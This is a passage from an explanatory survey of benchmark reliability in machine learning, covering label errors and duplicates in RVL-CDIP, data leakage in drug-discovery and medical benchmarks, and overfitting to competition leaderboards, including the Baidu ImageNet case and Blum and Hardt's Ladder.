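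Wisniewski and Yvon (2019) point out in *How Bad are PoS Tagger in Cross-Corpora Settings?* that taggers may also do worse on a new collection because its annotators followed different conventions. Søgaard and colleagues accept that this could explain their tagging figures but say it does not apply to the other six tasks.

The disagreement is partly about what a benchmark should estimate. Szymański and Gorman (2020) extended the case for resampling with a method that uses cross-validation on several datasets to estimate whether one tagger is better than another or the two are practically equivalent. They acknowledge that its estimates hold only if the datasets represent the population of interest. Resampling can show whether a tagger's lead on *Wall Street Journal* text is due to chance, but researchers need other text to test whether the lead extends beyond it.

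### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger test set | Luck of the test sample | Luck of the training sample; new sources | Four times the labels to halve the standard error |
| Several published splits | Much of the luck of both samples | New sources | One training run per split |
| Cross-validation on splits the researcher draws | The same, with as many splits as the budget allows | New sources; freedom to choose the splits | One training run per split |
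| Several independent test sets | Dependence on one source or period | Luck of the training sample | Collecting and consistently labelling new data |
| Deterministic split | Freedom to choose the split | Luck of both samples | Computing the split again whenever the data change |

*BenchMake* (Barnard, 2025) offers a deterministic split for scientific datasets that lack an official one. The program sorts the examples by a code computed from their contents, so their original order does not matter. It then finds extreme patterns in the data using non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates every example as a weighted sum of a limited number of profiles. For each profile, it moves the most similar remaining example into the test set. Two researchers with the same data and test-set size should get the same split without exchanging a list, but the published algorithm starts from small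 random numbers, so they would also need to use the same starting numbers.

Barnard tried the method on ten public datasets. On eight, the training and test sets differed more than under the existing or random splits, which Barnard counts as an advantage. On the other two, which describe molecules as strings of text, the method did no better than random splitting by these measures. Models scored lower on eight of the ten test sets.

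Making a test harder doesn't necessarily make it more realistic. A test set of extreme cases has a different distribution from the training data, so its score doesn't estimate the average error on ordinary cases. Søgaard and colleagues found that adversarial splits came closer to new-sample scores than random splits did on average, but were sometimes too pessimistic. Drug-discovery researchers often split molecules by chemical similarity, which at least lets them choose the kind of novelty they test. BenchMake's computing time also grows with the square of the number of examples, and adding data can change the split, making old and new scores impossible to compare.

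For systems with similar scores that researchers can retrain repeatedly, several published splits seem the best compromise. Everyone still uses the same examples, and the spread between splits shows how large a lead must be to suggest that one system is better. However, retraining Flair 20 times took Gorman and Bedrick substantial time on a computing grid. If researchers cannot retrain a model, for example because they can only query it through its owner's service, they can vary only the test data, by using larger or new test sets.

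## RVL-CDIP and drug-discovery datasets: errors built into standard splits

Averaging results over several splits makes them depend less on any one split, but it doesn't correct faults in the examples themselves. RVL-CDIP, the usual benchmark for sorting scanned documents by type, has several such faults. It contains 400,000 pages in 16 categories, such as letter, invoice and résumé. Its standard split assigns 320,000 pages to training and 40,000 each to validation and testing. The pages come from an archive made public through lawsuits against American tobacco companies. The best reported accuracy on the benchmark is 98.8%.

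For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) wrote definitions of the dataset's categories because its creators had never published any. Seven undergraduates then spent about two years checking all 400,000 labels against these definitions, and the project lead reviewed every label the students rejected or were unsure about. Larson and Leach found that 10.5% of the labels were wrong: 5.2% of pages fitted no category, 3.8% belonged in a different one, and 1.5% fitted more than one. The error rate was 1.5% for résumés but 31.3% for letters, many of which were really memos.

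Some of these errors depend on how the auditors defined the categories. Pictures of cheques, for example, appear under both "budget" and "invoice", and the new rules assign them to "budget" because they were more common there. But there are too many errors for definitions to explain them all. A model with 98.8% accuracy disagrees with the official label on only 1.2% of test pages, so it must give the wrong official label on almost nine tenths of the mislabelled pages.

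To find near-duplicates, Larson and Leach used an image model to pick the ten training pages most similar to each test page, then compared the small visual details and text in each pair. They found at least one match for 35.2% of test pages. Some matches are second scans of the same page, and others are copies of one form with different entries. Larson and Leach count the forms too, because the task is to recognise a document's type, which depends largely on its layout. On 1,472 pairs they had judged by hand, the method made no false matches and missed about one true match in six. The true figure is therefore probably above 35.2%, although they had set the method's thresholds on those same pairs.

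The validation set had almost the same rate, 35.4%, so duplicates must be spread through the whole collection, and a new random split would contain about as many.

The pages also contain a clue to their type that is unrelated to their content, which Kapoor and Narayanan would call an illegitimate feature. During the lawsuits, the parties stamped identification codes on about 92% of the pages, and pages with neighbouring numbers tend to be of the same type. Nearly every code on a handwritten page starts with 5. A classifier that used only the codes was right on 69% of test pages, compared with about 6% for random guessing.

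### The text that RVL-CDIP does not supply

Most leading models use the words on a page as well as its image, but RVL-CDIP contains only images. Researchers have to extract the text with optical character recognition (OCR) software, and the benchmark does not specify which program to use. Larson and Leach found 23 papers that used OCR. Of the 19 that name the software, eight used the free program Tesseract, three used EasyOCR, and eight used a commercial or in-house system. None of the 23 measured how accurately the software read the pages.

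Larson and Leach trained the same models with the same settings on text from Tesseract and on text from Amazon's Textract.

| Model | Accuracy with Tesseract | Accuracy with Textract | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on word frequencies | 82.0% | 90.2% | 8.3 |
| RoBERTa (text only) | 86.5% | 92.5% | 6.0 |
| BERT (text only) | 86.7% | 92.5% | 5.9 |
| LayoutLM (text and its position on the page) | 89.4% | 93.5% | 4.1 |

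LayoutLM's two successors brought much smaller gains in published accuracy, of 0.82 points from LayoutLM to LayoutLMv2 and 0.19 points from LayoutLMv2 to LayoutLMv3. The LayoutLM paper does not name the software used to extract text from the RVL-CDIP images, while LayoutLMv2 used a Microsoft service, so nobody can tell how much of the 0.82 points came from the better model.

With the standard dataset and split, researchers could not choose their own pages, but they could still choose this preprocessing step, which could matter more than the model. The gap may not always be so wide. Larson and Leach ran Tesseract without first cleaning up the images, and in an earlier paper the accuracies with Tesseract, EasyOCR and Google's software were within 0.7 points of one another. Even that difference is larger than the one between LayoutLMv2 and LayoutLMv3.

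### RVL-CDIP scores and rankings after correction

Larson and Leach repaired the labels, duplicates and codes separately and then together. They retrained 13 models, four of which appear below. DiT uses only the page image. The linear classifier combines word frequencies with image features from SigLIP, a general-purpose model not trained on RVL-CDIP.

| Repair | LayoutLMv3 | LayoutLM | Linear classifier | DiT |
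|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 93.4% | 93.1% | 92.8% |
| Drop test pages with a near-duplicate in training | 93.0% | 91.0% | 90.6% | 90.4% |
| Erase codes from test pages | 92.7% | 91.9% | 92.5% | 89.4% |
| Correct test labels only | 94.6% | 94.1% | 94.8% | 93.1% |
| Correct test and training labels | 97.5% | 96.7% | 97.1% | 95.9% |
| All three repairs, with retraining | 96.5% | 95.2% | 96.0% | 94.3% |

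Duplicates and codes had inflated the scores, while wrong labels had lowered them. Without the duplicates, the trained models scored 1.8 to 4.2 points lower. Image models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP did about as well on the remaining pages as on the full test set, so the drop did not come simply from those pages being harder. Correcting the labels and retraining raised scores by more than the other repairs lowered them, so with all three repairs, every retrained model scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher than before.

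The ranking of the 13 models hardly changed. The linear classifier overtook LayoutLM, and the four weakest models, which had started within 0.6 points of one another, changed places. Correcting only the test labels also put the linear classifier just ahead of LayoutLMv3. On the relabelled test pages, LayoutLMv3 still predicted the old, wrong label 76% of the time. Part of its original lead came from reproducing the labelling mistakes more often.

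Rankings changed far more on documents from other sources. Larson and Leach tested the models on 1,002 pages, mostly recent, from government and other websites. With the original training labels, LayoutLMv3 scored 83.7% and LayoutLM 91.0%. SigLIP 2, another general-purpose image model, scored 93.1%, although it scored only 54.0% on the official test set. Retraining LayoutLMv3 on corrected labels raised its score on the new pages to 97.2%, mainly because it became much better at recognising handwriting.

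### Why molecules are hard to divide

Drug-discovery research normally produces near-duplicates, because chemists who find a promising molecule make many variants of it, changing a few atoms at a time. These variants often behave alike, so a model trained on one can predict how the others behave without learning much chemistry. According to Chemistry World's *Benchmark flaws may be distorting AI drug-discovery leaderboards*, an audit of 51 datasets found conflicting labels and leakage between training and test data in many of them, and these flaws can change which algorithm appears best.

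A common measure of resemblance is Tanimoto similarity. A program lists the small structural fragments in each of two molecules and divides the number they share by the number found in either. If one molecule has 40 fragments, the other has 50 and they share 30, the similarity is

30 / (40 + 50 − 30) = 0.5.

Molecules with identical lists score 1.

There are three common ways to divide molecules between training and test sets. A random split ignores their structure. A scaffold split groups molecules by their scaffold (the rings and the chains connecting them) and keeps each group entirely in training or entirely in test. A time-based split trains on older measurements and tests on newer ones. The invented example below puts two of six molecules in the test set in each split.

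| Molecule | Scaffold | Year measured | Random split | Scaffold split | Time-based split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2015 | training | training | training |
| 2 | A | 2016 | **test** | training | training |
| 3 | A | 2021 | training | training | **test** |
| 4 | B | 2017 | training | **test** | training |
| 5 | B | 2018 | **test** | **test** | training |
| 6 | C | 2022 | training | training | **test** |

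Both test molecules have a close relative in training under the random split, but neither does under the scaffold split. The time-based split tests one new variant of a familiar scaffold and one molecule with a new scaffold, a mix that a laboratory deciding what to make next might face. This makes it the most realistic of the three, but it requires dates, which many public datasets lack. Across 129 dated datasets from outside chemistry, Roth found that ignoring dates raised the AUC by 0.023 on average where the data changed over time, and by almost nothing elsewhere.

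A scaffold split can still be too easy, because two scaffolds that differ by a single atom count as different. In *Beyond Scaffold Splits*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from the scaffold groups with the most unusual physical and chemical properties and the fewest neighbours. Across six tasks, such as predicting solubility or liver damage, the median increase in error was 87% compared with an ordinary scaffold split of the same size.

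The worst case was predicting whether a molecule can pass from the blood into the brain. A simple neural network's AUC fell from 0.879 to 0.409, which is worse than guessing. In this dataset, the more unusual molecules were less likely to enter the brain, but the network predicted the opposite. A graph neural network, which uses the molecule's atoms and bonds directly, scored 0.659 on the same test.

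Zheng and colleagues also tried two published methods for making difficult splits. None of the three methods produced the hardest split for every task, and one made a task slightly easier than the scaffold split had.

### LIT-PCBA: close relatives and unstable rankings

Virtual screening ranks a large library of molecules so that those active against a given protein come near the top. DUD-E, an older benchmark for this task, overlaps heavily with public databases. *When Does Context Help?* (2026) compared DUD-E with training data from one of these databases, ChEMBL, for ten proteins. On average, the training data contained 50% of DUD-E's active molecules but only 0.08% of its decoys, the molecules that a method should rank low. A model could therefore do well by giving high scores to molecules it had trained on.

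LIT-PCBA's creators released the drug-discovery benchmark in 2020 to avoid the faults of benchmarks like DUD-E. In *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark*, Huang, Knight and Naprienko (2025) found 2,491 inactive molecules in both its training set and its validation set, which researchers use for testing. They counted molecules as the same if they differed only in how their atoms are arranged in space. For one protein, they also found 323 pairs of active molecules with a Tanimoto similarity of at least 0.6, where one molecule was in the training set and the other in the validation set.

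Huang and colleagues tested how far memorising could go by ranking each test molecule by its similarity to the closest active molecule in the training set. They scored the ranking with the enrichment factor, the share of all active molecules that a method places in the top 1% of its ranking, divided by 1%. A random ranking scores about 1 on average. Their method involves no learning, but its median score across the benchmark's targets was 4.15, matching two methods from CHEESE, a system that compares molecules in three dimensions.

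This comparison favours the simple method. It had all the active training molecules, more than 4,000 for one protein, while the CHEESE methods compared each test molecule only with a few known binders from crystal structures. When Huang and colleagues gave their method only those binders, its median fell to 1.30. The experiment therefore shows that memorising is enough for a competitive score on LIT-PCBA, but not that the CHEESE methods got their scores that way.

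The ranking of methods on LIT-PCBA also depends on whether results are summarised by median or mean. In another CHEESE experiment, the published median enrichment factors were 1.46 and 1.80 for the system's two methods and 1.31 for a conventional fragment comparison. Huang and colleagues calculated the means from the same results, which put the conventional method ahead, at 2.49 against 2.18 for each CHEESE method. But this reversal depends on a single molecule. One protein has only six active test molecules, so placing one of them in the top 1% gives an enrichment factor of 16.7. Without that one success, the conventional method's mean would be about 1.4.

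### MassSpecGym: leaks through borrowed parts

MassSpecGym tests whether a model can identify a molecule from the masses of the pieces a mass spectrometer breaks it into. Its creators took care to keep test molecules structurally distant from training molecules. Even so, *MassSpecGym in the Wild* (Liu, Bushuiev and colleagues, 2026) found evaluation problems in at least 18 of the 26 papers that reported results on the benchmark in its first year.

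Some of the leaks came from components that researchers had trained on other data. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that ranks candidate molecules. When trained on the official data alone, it ranked the right molecule first 9.6% of the time. Adding simulated measurements for about four million other molecules raised the figure to 40.3%. Letting the simulator train on the test data and also simulate the test molecules raised it to 47.0%. Leakage therefore added nearly 7 points, far less than the genuine gain from the simulated data but easily enough to change the ranking of similar methods.

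Removing exact copies of test molecules from the training data is not always enough. The developers of a model called FRIGID removed them, but then chose extra training molecules because they resembled the test molecules. FRIGID's reported accuracy was 18.29%, and a revised evaluation with a different component gave 9.05%.

A model can also use information that the task is supposed to withhold. In one version of MassSpecGym, that information is the molecule's chemical formula. Discarding every candidate with the wrong formula raises the success rate of random guessing from 0.43% to 12.98%. Some papers still reported results for this version using methods that assume the formula is known.

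### Drug-property leaderboards

*Therapeutics Data Commons* (2021) introduced 22 datasets for predicting how the body absorbs, processes and removes a drug, and whether the drug is toxic. Each has a leaderboard and a fixed scaffold split. The test answers are public, so researchers can tune their models on them.

Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026), in *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, checked the top three entries on every leaderboard, ten different models in all. Only three passed. Four failed because the code was missing, would not install or crashed, so their results cannot be checked, but this does not mean their scores were too high.

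The other three had leaks. MiniMol, which ranked first on seven leaderboards, was pretrained on about six million other molecules. Its developers tried to remove the test molecules from that data by comparing standard text codes, but the same molecule can have different codes. The drug danazol, for example, stayed in the training data because its entry there did not specify how its atoms are arranged in space. *ToxLens* (Strømme, de Sá and Ascher, 2026) converts molecules to a common form before looking for duplicates, which catches some of these cases.

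The remaining two models, both by one developer, had a programming error. A function divided the data again before tuning, so some official test molecules ended up in the validation set. After Koleiev and colleagues corrected the error, one model fell from first place to third on its leaderboard and the other from second to eighth.

Koleiev and colleagues also deliberately tuned some of their own models on the test data, choosing input features and settings by test results. Both the scores and the leaderboard positions improved substantially. Even the models they present as properly tuned were not entirely independent of the test set, because the team skipped the last stage of tuning whenever a model already ranked first, and they needed its test score to know that. Several members of the team work for Receptor.AI, which developed these models, so they had an interest in the comparison.

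Similar tuning occurs in published work. *Training distribution determines the ceiling of drug-blind cancer sensitivity prediction* (2026) examined the code of PASO, a model that predicts how cancer cells respond to drugs. After each round of training, the code evaluated PASO on the test set and kept the version that scored best. The paper also reports leakage in 23 of 32 methods for such predictions.

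MapLight + GNN, one of the models that passed the leaderboard audit, kept its position on 13 of the 22 leaderboards, rose on five and fell on four. Only one of those falls was large.

### Brain scans: many duplicates, steady scores

In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) tested whether duplicates affect scores on a popular brain-scan dataset used to train models to recognise tumours. They found that 28.8% of its test images had a near-copy in the training set. Removing these test images changed the balanced accuracy (the average of a model's accuracies on each class) of nine kinds of model by only 0.009 on average.

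Even with the copies removed, the benchmark has two other problems. First, a patient's scan consists of many slices, and different slices from the same scan can be almost as informative as copies. The collection had no patient numbers, but Vangala and colleagues recovered many by matching images to an older dataset. Of the test images they could trace, 95.5% came from patients who also had images in the training set.

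The images also come from several sources with different proportions of tumours. Vangala and colleagues trained a program on file properties alone, such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings, and it separated scans with tumours from scans without them at a balanced accuracy of 0.959. The neural networks were not given these properties, but they could have picked up traces of an image's source in its pixels. So even if a model's score holds steady after duplicates are removed, we cannot tell whether it recognises tumours, new slices from patients in the training data or the source of the image.

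Testing on a second public collection may not help if it overlaps with the first. Vangala and colleagues found that 82.9% of one such collection was already in the first. Standard tools for finding duplicates can also report duplicates where there are none. A common method flagged 93% of the test images in a chest X-ray collection that had no duplicates, because chest X-rays look alike.

### Corrected versions

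Larson and Leach have released a corrected RVL-CDIP with new labels, lists of duplicates, pages without codes and the text from both OCR programs. Researchers can now use the same text, a choice the original dataset left open. The audit also found personal data on 15,956 pages, including 2,342 US Social Security numbers, and the new version replaces these with invented values. Liu and colleagues released MassSpecGym 1.5, with cleaner training data, standard scoring code and reference versions of leading models.

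The main drawback is that scores on the old and new versions are not comparable. LayoutLMv3 scores 94.8% on the original RVL-CDIP and 96.5% on the fully corrected one, so a new model that scores 96% on the corrected version has not beaten it. Old models also need retraining for a fair comparison on the new test set. Donut, a model that reads text directly from the image, fell from 95.2% to 86.0% on the corrected test set. Its developers had trained it on pages with codes, and Larson and Leach retrained LayoutLMv3 but did not retrain Donut because of the expense.

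Researchers may also keep using the old version. The developers of SlideChat, a model that answers questions about microscope images of tissue, noticed that their training data overlapped with a popular test set and reported a score on a filtered version. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) found that papers on at least four later models reported scores on the unfiltered version and presented them as tests on unfamiliar data. Using the original set made these scores easier to compare with earlier ones, but all the test cases overlapped with the training data.

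The Therapeutics Data Commons datasets have no version numbers, so scores on them can become as hard to compare as those on Iris. When Koleiev and colleagues reran one of the models that passed their audit, its average error was 0.271 instead of the published 0.256. They suspect that the data had changed in the meantime, but could not confirm it.

### Blind challenges

In a blind challenge, teams submit predictions before the organisers publish the answers, as they did in the Fragile Families Challenge. In drug discovery, the answers are new laboratory measurements. *Blind Challenges Let Us See the Path Forward for Predictive Models* (2025) argues for this approach because it is unclear whether drug-discovery models are as good as their published scores suggest.

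OpenADMET and ExpansionRx recently ran a challenge on drug properties. According to Collaborative Drug Discovery's *Applying Real World Drug Discovery Experience in the OpenADMET ExpansionRx Blind Challenge*, teams could see their scores on part of the data during the contest, and the organisers used a separate test set for the final ranking. The second-placed team, from the drug company Merck, had added the company's private data to its training set. By contrast, *ChemProp multi-task models for predicting ADME properties in the Polaris challenge* (2025) describes an entry that used only public data in another blind challenge.

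Blind challenges therefore give all entrants the same test but not the same training data, much like the open condition in DARPA's 1993 speech tests. To tell whether an entrant scored well because of a better method or a larger private dataset, organisers would need a second category like DARPA's controlled condition, in which everyone trains on the same data.

Blind challenges are also infrequent, because each needs new laboratory work. Once the organisers publish the answers, the data become an ordinary public test set. In mass spectrometry, the Critical Assessment of Small Molecule Identification contest has run six times since 2012. Liu and colleagues say this irregular schedule makes it hard to use for continuous development, which is one reason researchers still need fixed benchmarks such as MassSpecGym.

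## Competition leaderboards: repeated scoring on a hidden test set

In many machine-learning contests, the host scores new predictions against the same hidden labels for weeks or months. The host publishes the test cases without these labels. Each team submits its predictions and receives a score, which also sets its place on the leaderboard.

Each score reveals a little about the hidden answers. Suppose a test has ten yes-or-no questions and a team's first submission scores 60%. The team changes its answer to question 1 and scores 70%, so the new answer must be right. By changing one answer at a time, the team could learn all ten answers in eight more submissions. A researcher who tries an idea, sees the score rise and keeps the idea is using the same kind of information, usually without meaning to. Duda and Hart warned about this kind of training on test data in 1973. They wrote that it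 "often escapes attention until new test samples are obtained", in a passage that Hardt and Recht reprint.

Kaggle, the most widely used contest platform, sets aside new test samples from the start. Like the Fragile Families Challenge, it scores entries on a public part of the test set during the contest and on a private part for the final ranking. It does not tell teams which cases are in which part. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) explains that the private part is meant to limit overfitting to the public leaderboard. Kaggle also limits how often teams can submit.

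A contest on detecting the Higgs boson, which drew nearly 2,000 participants, shows why a private leaderboard is useful. Luboš Motl's team was first on the public leaderboard but eighth on the private one. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had "played" the public leaderboard by adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise its score. Most of its performance was real, since it still beat almost everyone on the private leaderboard.

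### Baidu and the ImageNet test server

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a contest in recognising the contents of photographs, limited each team to two submissions a week to its test server. In May 2015 its organisers found that a team from the Chinese search company Baidu had got around the limit. According to ImageNet (2015), the team used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 in five days in March. The limit would have allowed about 48 in that period.

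The Register (2015) reported that Baidu had claimed a record error rate of 4.58%, against 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft. The organisers explained that a team could use the test scores from extra submissions to pick the best of many similar systems and to decide which methods to develop further.

The benefit of picking the best of many submissions is easy to estimate. The test set had 100,000 images, so a 4.58% error rate had a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points. The best of 200 unrelated systems of equal quality would, by chance, look about 0.18 points better than it was, which is close to Baidu's 0.22-point lead over Google. If the submissions were mostly variants of one system, they shared most of their mistakes, so the benefit was much smaller. Nobody can calculate how much the team gained by letting test scores guide its research.

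The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with other groups' and asked it not to submit anything for 12 months. The team apologised and added a note to its paper. VentureBeat's *Baidu fires researcher who told subordinates to break rules* reports that the company's inquiry found a team leader had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit, and that the company fired Ren Wu, the paper's lead author. Wu denied breaking any rules and called the allegation of cheating "completely baseless" in an email quoted by AIwire (2015).

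### Why adaptive choices cost more

Testing many models on one test set does little harm if researchers choose all the models before seeing any scores. For k such models and n test cases, the largest gap between any model's score and its true accuracy grows only like

√(log k / n).

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that any of the k scores is off by more than ε to at most 2k × exp(−2ε²n). With 10,000 test cases, a single score is within 1.4 percentage points of the truth with at least 95% probability. With the same probability, all the scores are within 2.3 points for 1,000 models and within 3.0 points for a million.

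The calculation fails if a team designs its second model after seeing the first model's score, because the second model then depends on the test cases. A guarantee now has to cover every model the team might have submitted, including those it would have built if the scores had been different. Gelman and Loken made the same point about analyses that a researcher would have run on different data. If each score could lead to any of ten next models, there are about 10ᵏ possible sequences of k models. The logarithm of 10ᵏ is proportional to k, so the error can grow like

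√(k / n).

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that produces an error of this size without learning anything about the task. With 10,000 yes-or-no test cases, it works like this:

1. Make 1,000 lists of answers by tossing a coin for every case.
2. Submit them all. The scores average 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.
3. Keep the lists that scored above 50%. There will be about 500, with an average score of about 50.4%.
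4. For each case, take the answer that most of the kept lists give, and submit the result.

On a typical test case, about 252 of the 500 kept lists are right, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 11.2. The average is 2 / 11.2 ≈ 0.18 standard deviations above the 250 needed for a majority, so the majority vote is right about 57% of the time. On new cases, the vote scores 50% because the coin tosses are unrelated to the answers.

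The best single list of the 1,000 would score about 51.6%, within the 2.3-point limit for models fixed in advance. The vote far exceeds that limit, although it is the only submission that depends on earlier scores. With 4,000 lists, the vote would score about 64%.

Rounding the scores doesn't help much. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works when each score is off by as much as 1/√n, where n is the number of test cases. For 10,000 cases, that is one percentage point. Kaggle was rounding its scores to 0.00001, which is a thousand times finer.

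### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence is an algorithm called the Ladder, which tells a team its new score only if the score is clearly better than the team's previous best. The organiser first chooses a step size η. For each submission, the Ladder then does the following:

1. It computes the submission's error rate on the test set.
2. It checks whether this is lower than the error rate on display by more than η.
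3. If so, it rounds the new error rate to the nearest multiple of η and displays it.
4. If not, it displays the old figure again.

The invented example below uses a step of 1 percentage point.

| Submission | Actual error on the test set | Error needed for a new display | Displayed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.3% | any | 20% |
| 2 | 19.6% | below 19% | 20% |
| 3 | 18.8% | below 19% | 19% |
| 4 | 18.2% | below 18% | 19% |
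| 5 | 17.6% | below 18% | 18% |

The team never learns that its second submission was slightly better than its first, so it cannot combine small lucky gains. The displayed score can change only a limited number of times, because each change lowers it by at least about one step and it cannot fall below zero. This allows far fewer possible histories than an ordinary leaderboard does, so a guarantee has to cover far fewer models.

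With a suitable step size, the displayed figure is very likely to differ from the true error rate of the best model so far by no more than a constant times

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

This bound depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm. With 10,000 test cases, going from 1,000 submissions to a million raises it by about 13%, whereas √(k/n) grows 32-fold. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method's worst-case error can grow more slowly than √(log k / n), which is below this bound, so there may be room for improvement.

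The guarantee is weak in practice. For 1,000 submissions and 10,000 cases, Blum and Hardt's theorem guarantees only that the displayed error is within about 16 points of the truth, even with the best step size. That margin is larger than the 7 points the voting attack gains on an ordinary leaderboard. The Ladder did much better than this in simulation. When Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 4,000 random public labels, the Ladder's displayed error was no further off than one would expect from picking the best of the random lists.

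Their simulation used a version that sets its step size automatically. It displays a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference. In the MNIST example, two classifiers disagreed on 50 of 10,000 digits, giving a standard error of about 7 digits, so a lead of 30 digits would change the display but a lead of 5 would not. Blum and Hardt admit that this rule is a heuristic, because the usual theory behind the test does not hold for adaptively chosen models.

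They also used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality. It changed a few places in the top ten, but the differences were not statistically significant. This suggests that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest, but it is not evidence of a benefit, because this contest had little overfitting to prevent.

The Ladder does not guarantee an accurate score for every submission, so a team that fails to improve cannot tell whether it missed by a little or a lot. Blum and Hardt gave up this information deliberately, because earlier work had shown, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, that no efficient method can accurately score many more than n² adaptively chosen models. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes a more general method that answers questions about test data through an algorithm designed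 to depend very little on any single case, but the Ladder is more accurate for leaderboards.

Running a separate Ladder for each team also assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test set must grow roughly in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds to maintain a given accuracy. A team with 30 accounts, like Baidu's, would therefore need about 30 times as many test cases. Blum and Hardt suggest instead running one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard, which does not depend on who owns which account.

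All these methods need a host who keeps the test labels secret. Anyone can compute as many exact scores as they like on a benchmark such as MNIST, whose test labels are public.

### Overfitting in 120 Kaggle contests

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 Kaggle classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each to see whether contestants do what a determined attacker could do in theory. Kaggle scores every submission on both public and private test cases but reveals the private score only after the deadline. If both sets of cases come from the same population, public scores that are consistently higher than private ones are a sign of adaptive overfitting.

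Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by accuracy. They plotted public against private accuracy for all submissions, repeated this for the 10% with the highest public scores, and calculated how often randomly splitting the test set would produce gaps between the two scores as large as those they saw.

The average gap between the public and private scores was within 2 percentage points in 29 of the 34 accuracy contests, and the private score was higher about as often as the public one. In the other five, the gap was larger and the average public score was higher.

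| Contest | Public cases | Private cases | Likely cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot surface detection | 852 | 853 | The two parts came from different distributions |
| Decoding brain recordings | 1,745 | 2,313 | Only seven people supplied the recordings, and the division was not random |
| Sentiment of reviews | 400 | 100 | Small test set |
| A Korean machine-learning course | 209 | 209 | Small test set |
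| Detecting text in images | 90 | 210 | Small test set |

Roelofs and colleagues do not count these five as examples of adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap shrank among the very best submissions. However, the theory predicts the most overfitting on small test sets, so leaving out the five makes the overall result more reassuring. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test cases as protection.

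The problem was milder in the larger contests. In many of them, the gaps between public and private scores were larger than chance would explain, most often among the top 10% of submissions and least often among teams' first submissions. Adaptive overfitting would produce this pattern, but the gaps were typically below 1 point, and with large test sets even a tiny gap is statistically significant. A speech recognition contest had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public test cases, yet its leading submissions did slightly better on the private cases than on the public ones.

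Several things could explain why real contests are so far from the worst case. Each team makes only a small share of the submissions. Contestants try methods they expect to work rather than guessing at random, and their models tend to make the same mistakes, so their scores differ less by chance. Blum and Hardt add that a team that keeps only clear improvements on its previous best is in effect applying the Ladder to its own submissions.

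Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes machine learning more reliable. Their data cannot settle this, because Kaggle limits submissions and contestants know that a private score will decide the result. A researcher who publishes a score on a public benchmark faces neither constraint. The study gives stronger support to their conclusion that differences between populations may be a more pressing problem than reuse. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) also gives less weight to reuse and argues that the field should treat leakage as the most important pitfall.

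Large changes in rank at the end of a contest are poor evidence of overfitting. If hundreds of teams have nearly equal scores, small random differences between the public and private test cases can move a team many places even if no team has tuned its model to the public leaderboard.

### Large and small gains in a muscle-ultrasound contest

Averages over thousands of submissions are little help in judging whether a particular improvement is real. Kooklan (2026), in *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound*, tracked the individual decisions behind his own contest entry. The task was to measure the thickness of a muscle and the length and angle of its fibre bundles in ultrasound images. The public leaderboard used 103 images and the private one 206. A team's score was its average error on a common scale, so lower was better. Kooklan's main entry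 scored 0.239 on the public leaderboard and 0.276 on the private one.

Kooklan compared 65 pairs of submissions that differed in a single change and checked whether each change had the same effect, for better or worse, on both sets of images.

| Size of the effect on the public score | Changes | Same direction on the private score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or more | 29 | 23 (79%) |
| 0.003 to 0.01 | 15 | 10 (67%) |
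| Below 0.003 | 21 | 12 (57%) |

Working out the scale and pixel shape of each image from the layout of the scanner's screen gave the biggest improvement, cutting the best public score from 0.530 to 0.445 and the private score from 0.573 to 0.445. By contrast, only 9 of 20 small corrections made late in the contest moved the public and private scores in the same direction, about what chance would produce. The corrections that Kooklan kept for the main entry improved its public score by 0.009 and made its private score very slightly worse.

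Kooklan estimates that with about 100 public images, a late correction had to change the public score by roughly 0.011 to 0.017 to be distinguishable from chance. Most of the late corrections changed it by only 0.002 to 0.004. Even large effects could be misleading, as when Kooklan kept an old model because two newer ones had worsened the public score by 0.014 and 0.009, though both would have improved the private score.

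These percentages are rough because they come from one contestant's analysis of one entry, and many of the 65 comparisons share a starting point. They still fit the theory that a few dozen adaptive decisions are enough for luck to inflate the score on a small test set, while an improvement much larger than the noise usually holds up on new data.

### Leaderboards with several criteria

The Ladder and most of the Kaggle evidence concern a single score. Many current benchmarks for language models report results on several tasks and let readers decide how much each matters. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that reporting results this way can undo much of the Ladder's protection.

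The Ladder works because few submissions can beat the previous best by a clear margin. But when there are several criteria, a submission can be best in many different ways. The table adapts an example from Allouah and Duchi with three models submitted one after another.

| Model | Error on task 1 | Error on task 2 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
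| 3 | 90% | 10% | 50% |

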